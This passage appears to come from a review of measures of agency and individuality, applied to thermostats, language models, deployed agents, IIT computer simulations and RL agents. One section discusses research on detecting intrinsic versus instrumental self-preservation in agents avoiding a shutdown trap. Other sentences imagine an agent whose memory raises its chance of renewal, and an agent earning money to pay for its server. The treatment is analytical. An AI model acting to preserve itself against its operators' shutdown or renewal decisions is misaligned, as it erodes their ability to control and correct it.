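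The classification of thermostats is less convincing. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is the engineering name for switching something fully on or off. In Class I, it should be possible to work out the input from the output, apart from noise. But a heater that is on doesn't reveal whether the room is at 5°C or 15°C. Their simulated switch avoids this problem because a fixed timing signal turns it on and off regardless of the input, so it isn't much like a thermostat.

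The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what the investigator counts as the rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations. If the investigator treats the sensitivity as another internal state, the whole device follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The same applies to any Class III system whose G is fixed. The distinction can still be useful when some quantities change much more slowly than others, but the classes then describe the investigator's choice of model as well as the system.

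If agents must belong to Class III, the Go-playing network that reacts only to the current position is not an agent, although Orseau and colleagues would describe it as one. Class III includes a bacterium that adjusts its sensitivity as the concentration of a chemical rises. But it also seems to include a pebble in a river, because each tumble slightly changes the pebble's shape and therefore how it responds to the next push.

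## Can the criteria be applied to artificial systems?

The designers of a Go-playing network know exactly which parts belong to it. It is harder to say what belongs to a language model, because the same name covers a file of numbers, a running program and a partner in conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) lists the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what a user is talking to: the model, one piece of hardware running it, a "thread" tied to a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can last across conversations. Chalmers prefers the virtual instance when one model produces all the replies and the thread when several do. The information measures face the same problem, because their scores depend on which variables the investigator includes in the system.

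### Four boundaries for one language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In a forward pass, the text so far goes through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An investigator could therefore choose any of four systems:

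- the activity inside the network during one forward pass
- the loop, which consists of the network and the text it keeps extending
- the deployed agent, which adds stored memories and tools such as a web browser
- the hardware that runs all of this

Suppose a user sends one of about a million equally likely messages (20 bits), and the model has written 100 tokens in reply, each adding 1 bit that the earlier text doesn't determine. If the system is the loop, its self-prediction (A*) is 120 bits because the text keeps everything already written, and a log file of the conversation would get the same score.

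The loop's environment-conditioned autonomy (A) depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is only the user's message, A is 100 bits, all from the random choice of tokens. A program that always picked the most probable token would have an A of 0. The original program would also have an A of 0 if the environment included the user's screen, because the screen shows the whole conversation. Conditioning on the screen discounts information that the system itself put there, as with the café whose owner sets the sign.

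If the system is the activity inside the network, A is 0 because the text determines that activity. A* is still high because consecutive passes read almost the same text. The shadow of a parked car scores the same way. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, add nothing to either score if the investigator studies only one model. In a population of eight equally common models, they would add 3 bits to both, like the bacterium's gene.

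Integrated information is harder to assign. A forward pass is purely feed-forward on a diagram of the network, so its φs is zero by Albantakis and colleagues' definition. Returning the output to the input creates a loop, but the upper layers can influence the lower ones only through the chosen token. With 100,000 possible tokens, cutting that link loses at most about 17 ibits per step, however large the network is. The loop is therefore likely to be weakly integrated for its size. However, this analysis uses a diagram of the program, whereas IIT applies to physical units, such as those of the chip running it.

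Semantic information requires a measure of viability, and a deployed agent's viability depends on its operator. Suppose an operator renews an agent each month if it passes a check, and the agent passes 90% of the time with its memory intact but 30% of the time with its memory scrambled. If viability is the probability of still running, the memory has a value of 0.6, the difference between the two rates. The value would be 0 if the operator renewed the agent regardless. If the operator shut the agent down as soon as it finished its work, an accurate memory could have a negative value because it would help the agent finish sooner, just as a salmon's sense of direction leads it to where it spawns and dies.

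| System | A* | A | φs | Value of information for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | High | 0, given the text | 0, on the diagram | None, without a period of survival |
| Loop | 120 bits | 100 bits, or 0 if the screen is outside | Probably low for its size | Depends on who ends the conversation |
| Deployed agent | 120 bits plus stored memories | Depends on copies held elsewhere | Unknown | Depends on the operator |
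| Hardware | Depends on the variables recorded | Depends on the variables recorded | 0 for one small computer as a whole | Depends on the operator |

Only the φs of the small computer comes from a published calculation. The other entries are inferences from the definitions and from how language models usually work.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) argues that causal power needs a physical base that sustains it against dissipation. An organism does much of this work itself, whereas people supply a server's electricity and replace its parts. If an agent earned money to pay for its server, information that helped it do so would contribute to its survival in a less arbitrary way, but the connection would still depend on someone accepting the payment.

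### Does a simulation inherit borders?

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that a computer simulating a brain, or any other highly integrated system, wouldn't thereby acquire the same causal structure. They compared small networks of logic units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them exactly.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the main example. The target has four units, which form a single complex. The computer has 117 units and works as follows:

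1. Data registers hold the simulated states of the four target units.
2. Program registers hold a table of what the target does in each state.
3. A multiplexer, which selects among inputs, uses the current state and the table to find the next state.
4. A clock lets the new state into the data registers. The whole cycle takes eight updates.

The target and the computer go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. But the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the computer simulates a different four-unit target with a very different causal structure, its complexes remain simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units doesn't reproduce the target's structure.

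This is strong evidence about what IIT implies for that computer, because the researchers calculated the result rather than guessing from the wiring. For larger machines, Marshall and colleagues argue from the design that a bigger computer of this kind could simulate any target but would still have the bottlenecks that break it up. The processors that run language models do far more in parallel than the 117-unit computer, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

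*Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes much further, concluding that such a computer is an aggregate of "dust" that doesn't exist for itself and therefore can't cause anything. This conclusion depends on IIT's view that only complexes truly exist. Someone who uses φs just to draw boundaries can accept that the computer isn't one causal unit and still say that it caused a door to open. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies a similar standard to agency, requiring an agent's true goals to show in its intrinsic causal structure. By this standard, a robot controlled by the 117-unit computer would have no goals of its own, however well it behaved.

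Critics object that IIT tells investigators to look for the highest φs at every level of description. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chalmers asked why this search wouldn't find the simulated system inside the computer, since that system has a high Φ when built directly. The paper's answer is that the simulated units influence one another only through shared components such as the processor, which keep Φ low at every level.

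Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make two further objections. First, treating hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system, and the system's own organisation might be clearer in other variables, such as mixtures of many hardware signals. Second, the verdict depends on IIT's exclusion rule. If a system can be an entity at more than one scale, small complexes in the hardware don't rule out a larger one in the simulation. Kanai and Ma don't claim that the exclusion rule is wrong. They also hold that a simulation has the structure of its target only if interventions on its internal parts have corresponding effects, so a lookup table with the right outputs would fail.

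The second objection seems right for drawing boundaries, as it did for an ant and its colony. But dropping exclusion alone might not restore the simulated system's border, because the groups of gates that represent the four simulated units may also fail IIT 4.0's requirement that large units themselves be integrated.

### Why wiring matters more than ability

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch originally expected computers to have a low Φ because each transistor depends on only a tiny subset of the others. A recent proof shows that this limited dependence doesn't guarantee a low Φ.

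In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studied rings in which each unit's next state is the XOR of its own state and those of its two clockwise neighbours. Mayeux proved that every such ring with at least eight units is a complex if its number of units isn't divisible by three. When all the units are on, Φ is more than 26 million for a ring of 20 units and more than 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. The 117-unit computer could be extended to simulate either ring, yet none of its own complexes has a Φ above 6.

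These rings do nothing we would normally call intelligent, and self-prediction doesn't distinguish them from inert objects. At these sizes, the XOR rule never sends two different states to the same next state, so a 40-unit ring with a random starting state has an A* of 40 bits, the same as 40 resting coins.

Φ depends on hardware because it measures how physical units respond when someone sets their states. Observational measures such as A* depend on hardware only through the variables the investigator records. Suppose two servers run the same model and always produce the same text, but one stores intermediate results for earlier tokens while the other recalculates them from the text at every step. The text has the same A* on both servers. But if an experimenter alters an intermediate result after the network has used it, later text can change on the server that stores results and not on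 the one that recalculates them.

A single server can have many values of A*, depending on whether A* is calculated from the text, the weights or the processor's temperature. Moving a model to a neuromorphic chip, which is designed to resemble a brain, could change its Φ without changing its output. Marshall and colleagues propose testing neuromorphic hardware, which lacks the central bottlenecks of an ordinary computer and might support a large complex.

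### Bipredictability in trained agents

Measurements on artificial agents mostly use what passes between the agent and its environment. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, introduced bipredictability, P, to monitor reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. It is:

P = I(observation, action; next observation) / [H(observation) + H(action) + H(next observation)]

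The highest possible value is 0.5. The shared information can't exceed the entropy of either side, so it can't be more than half of the total.

Hafez and colleagues measured P in 21 trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agents, which observe 17 quantities and control six joints, had an average P of 0.33 ± 0.02. Hafez and colleagues also report values of 0.275 for conversations with three leading language models and about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. They conclude that responding to observations has an "informational cost" that keeps P in agents well below the ceiling.

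There is a simpler explanation for much of this difference. Successive observations come from the same stream and usually have about the same entropy, H. The shared information can't exceed H, so:

P ≤ H / [2H + H(action)]

The limit is 0.5 if there are no actions and 1/3 if actions are as varied as observations, whether or not the actions respond to anything. A dial with eight positions shows this.

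| What happens to the dial | H(observation) | H(action) | Shared information | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It moves one place by itself | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0.50 |
| Someone turns it by a random amount | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.33 |
| Someone turns it one place from an even number, three from an odd one | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.43 |

The last person responds to the dial and gets a higher P than the one who ignores it, so a value near 1/3 does not indicate agency.

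A P of 1/3 could also be an artifact of the estimation method. Hafez and colleagues sorted each quantity into three bins, grouped the quantities by body part to limit the number of combinations, and calculated P over windows of 300 steps. If no combination recurred within a window, though, the estimates of all three entropies and the shared information would be log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and P would be exactly 1/3 even for pure noise. Hafez and colleagues leave a formal test of other bin counts and window lengths to later work.

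The method is more promising as a monitor. The researchers disturbed the agents in eight ways, such as adding noise to their sensors or increasing gravity. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for monitoring the reward. But an alarm went off if any of the four quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline in any of about 700 windows. If the quantities were normally distributed, each would exceed that threshold about twice by chance. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a dedicated test for false alarms on undisturbed agents.

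P measures coupling, so even a perfect estimate of it would not identify a boundary. The investigator decides beforehand what counts as an observation or an action, and the calculation doesn't compare that division with any other. P also includes what the observation predicts by itself, so it doesn't show how much of the result the agent determined.

### Does an agent remain the same agent?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, address the persistence of language-model agents over time. A language model keeps no internal record of past interactions unless the surrounding program supplies one, and small changes in wording can change its answers. They propose five scores:

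| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | How many separately started agents give the same description of themselves |
| Continuity | How often an agent correctly recalls something from earlier in a session |
| Consistency | How often it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions |
| Persistence | How similar its descriptions of itself and its goals are from one session to the next |
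| Recovery | How far corrections bring it back after a misleading prompt |

*Source: Perrier and Bennett.*

To test continuity, a tester might tell the agent that its ID is 2934 and ask for the ID three steps later. In the first experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves gradually drifted from their setup prompts.

Continuity is the closest of the five to self-prediction, since both require earlier information to survive. It has the same weakness, because a searchable log file could get a perfect score. Recovery resembles the robustness that Krakauer and colleagues wanted to add to their measures, but the tester supplies the corrections, so a high score doesn't show that the agent can repair itself.

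Identifiability works against individuality in one respect. It is highest when all agents started from the same prompt describe themselves the same way, so nobody could tell the copies apart by asking them. It measures whether a role is well defined, not how many individuals play it. None of the five scores tests where an agent's boundary lies, because the prompt has already specified the agent. A self-description can also be stable without being accurate.

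### Survival as an end or a means

An agent may avoid being shut down because it values its own survival or because it needs to keep running to achieve something else. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) proposes a test to tell these apart. If the test worked, it would be relevant to Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition.

Altman simulated agents on a ten-by-ten grid with a goal and a shutdown trap. Some agents maximised their survival time, and others their reward from the task. A quantum Boltzmann machine, run on an ordinary computer, encoded the agents' positions, actions and rewards in eight hidden units. Altman then divided these units into two halves and calculated the entropy of one half. Altman reasoned that a deeply held survival goal would link the two halves more closely and so raise this entropy.

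In the main experiment, entropy was higher for the survival agents by 0.381 on average, and the full set of tests classified every agent correctly. In a separate series of agents that valued survival to different degrees, the correlation between entropy and the weight on survival was 0.93. But the method failed when Altman moved it to a one-dimensional corridor without retraining, and the entropy difference almost vanished on a 50-by-50 grid. The method also misclassified 40% to 75% of the agents that mimicked survival agents. A small language model given the same records showed no clear difference between the two kinds of agent.

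A deeper problem is that Altman's energy formula is a sum of terms for single hidden units, with no term linking two units. For any given input, the two halves are therefore independent, and the entropy of one half is the sum of its units' separate entropies, so it can't measure how closely the halves are linked.

The test also uses only the agents' records. If two agents with different objectives behaved identically, they would have the same records and so the same scores. The successful classifications must therefore reflect differences in behaviour. Such differences are plausible here, since an agent whose only objective is to stay alive has no reason to visit the goal.

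A working version would still not measure autonomy in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. A programmer can give an agent the goal of surviving but no processes that maintain it. Bacteria do maintain themselves, without representing survival as a goal.

### Finding agents by changing the world

Intervening on a system can reveal more than a record of its behavior can. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, searches for agents in a causal model using the idea that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Suppose a mouse chooses between two paths, one leading to cheese. An experimenter moves the cheese to the other path and gives the mouse time to learn. If the mouse changes its choice, the position of the cheese was part of the reason for that choice.

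The model has ordinary variables for events, such as which path the mouse takes, and mechanism variables for the rules behind those events, such as where the cheese is or how the mouse chooses. One algorithm uses interventions to find which rules change in response to changes in others. A second uses the resulting graph to identify decisions and the outcomes they are meant to bring about, and a third converts a graph of agents back into a graph of mechanisms.

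The test gives a sensible result for a thermostat, which isn't an agent by this standard because it doesn't adapt when its actions have new consequences. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But the result depends on what the investigator counts as part of the system and how long the experiment lasts. A system made up of the thermostat and an owner who rewires it would adapt. A neural network with fixed weights may not adapt, although further training would make it do so. A language-model agent might change its plan within one conversation after reading that a tool now works differently, so it could pass the test where a simpler fixed network fails.

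*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but criticises it for treating two versions of essentially the same causal model differently. In the mouse example, the earlier algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes mechanism variables. The algorithm also requires some variables to represent what agents value. The newer method uses ordinary causal models and measures the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Like Orseau and colleagues' calculation, it relies on how well a goal predicts behaviour.

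Both approaches look for agents among variables that someone has already defined. They can show that "which path the mouse takes" is a decision, but not which cells belong to the mouse. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) suggests searching for the boundary by choosing the smallest one that gives the most goal-directed work relative to the information processed. An investigator could then compare a language model with and without its tools, but would first have to specify the goal. The proposal remains theoretical.

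### Obstacles to measuring deployed systems

There are too many possible states for an investigator to estimate their probabilities by counting. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of only 20 tokens. For the text a model writes, the investigator can use the probabilities the model calculates for each token. Summing the negative logarithms of these probabilities within each reply, then averaging over many replies, estimates the entropy of a reply. In the earlier example, this would give the 100 bits. No such probabilities are available for the activity inside the network or the behaviour of users.

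Marshall and colleagues say that finding out how each unit responds isn't a major obstacle to calculating Φ for a machine, because engineers already know its design. The calculation is still difficult because the search is so large. The bottlenecks that keep φs low in an ordinary computer also make φs easier to calculate, so the machines most likely to have a large complex are the hardest to test.

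Experimenters can intervene on software more easily than on a cell. They can copy an agent, change one memory and run both versions from an otherwise identical state. But a deployed agent may send emails or spend money, so scrambling its memory could harm other people. Running it in a sealed test environment avoids this but replaces the surroundings the measurement was meant to include. The experimenter also has to choose which states to set. Almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so choosing every possible string with equal probability would mostly test how the model responds to nonsense, much as uniform interventions on a cell would mostly test dead cells.

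Finally, running many copies of one model at once raises the problem of how to count exact copies, and it can also create misleading correlations. Suppose an operator tosses a coin each day to choose which of two versions of a model to run, and each version greets users differently. The greetings of two copies would then share 1 bit of information, even if the copies never exchanged a message. An investigator who recorded only the conversations could take the copies for parts of one system. Intervening might not settle the question, because the result depends on what is changed. Changing one copy's greeting by hand would leave the other's as it was, which suggests two systems, but changing the shared file from which both copies load their weights would change both greetings, which suggests one.
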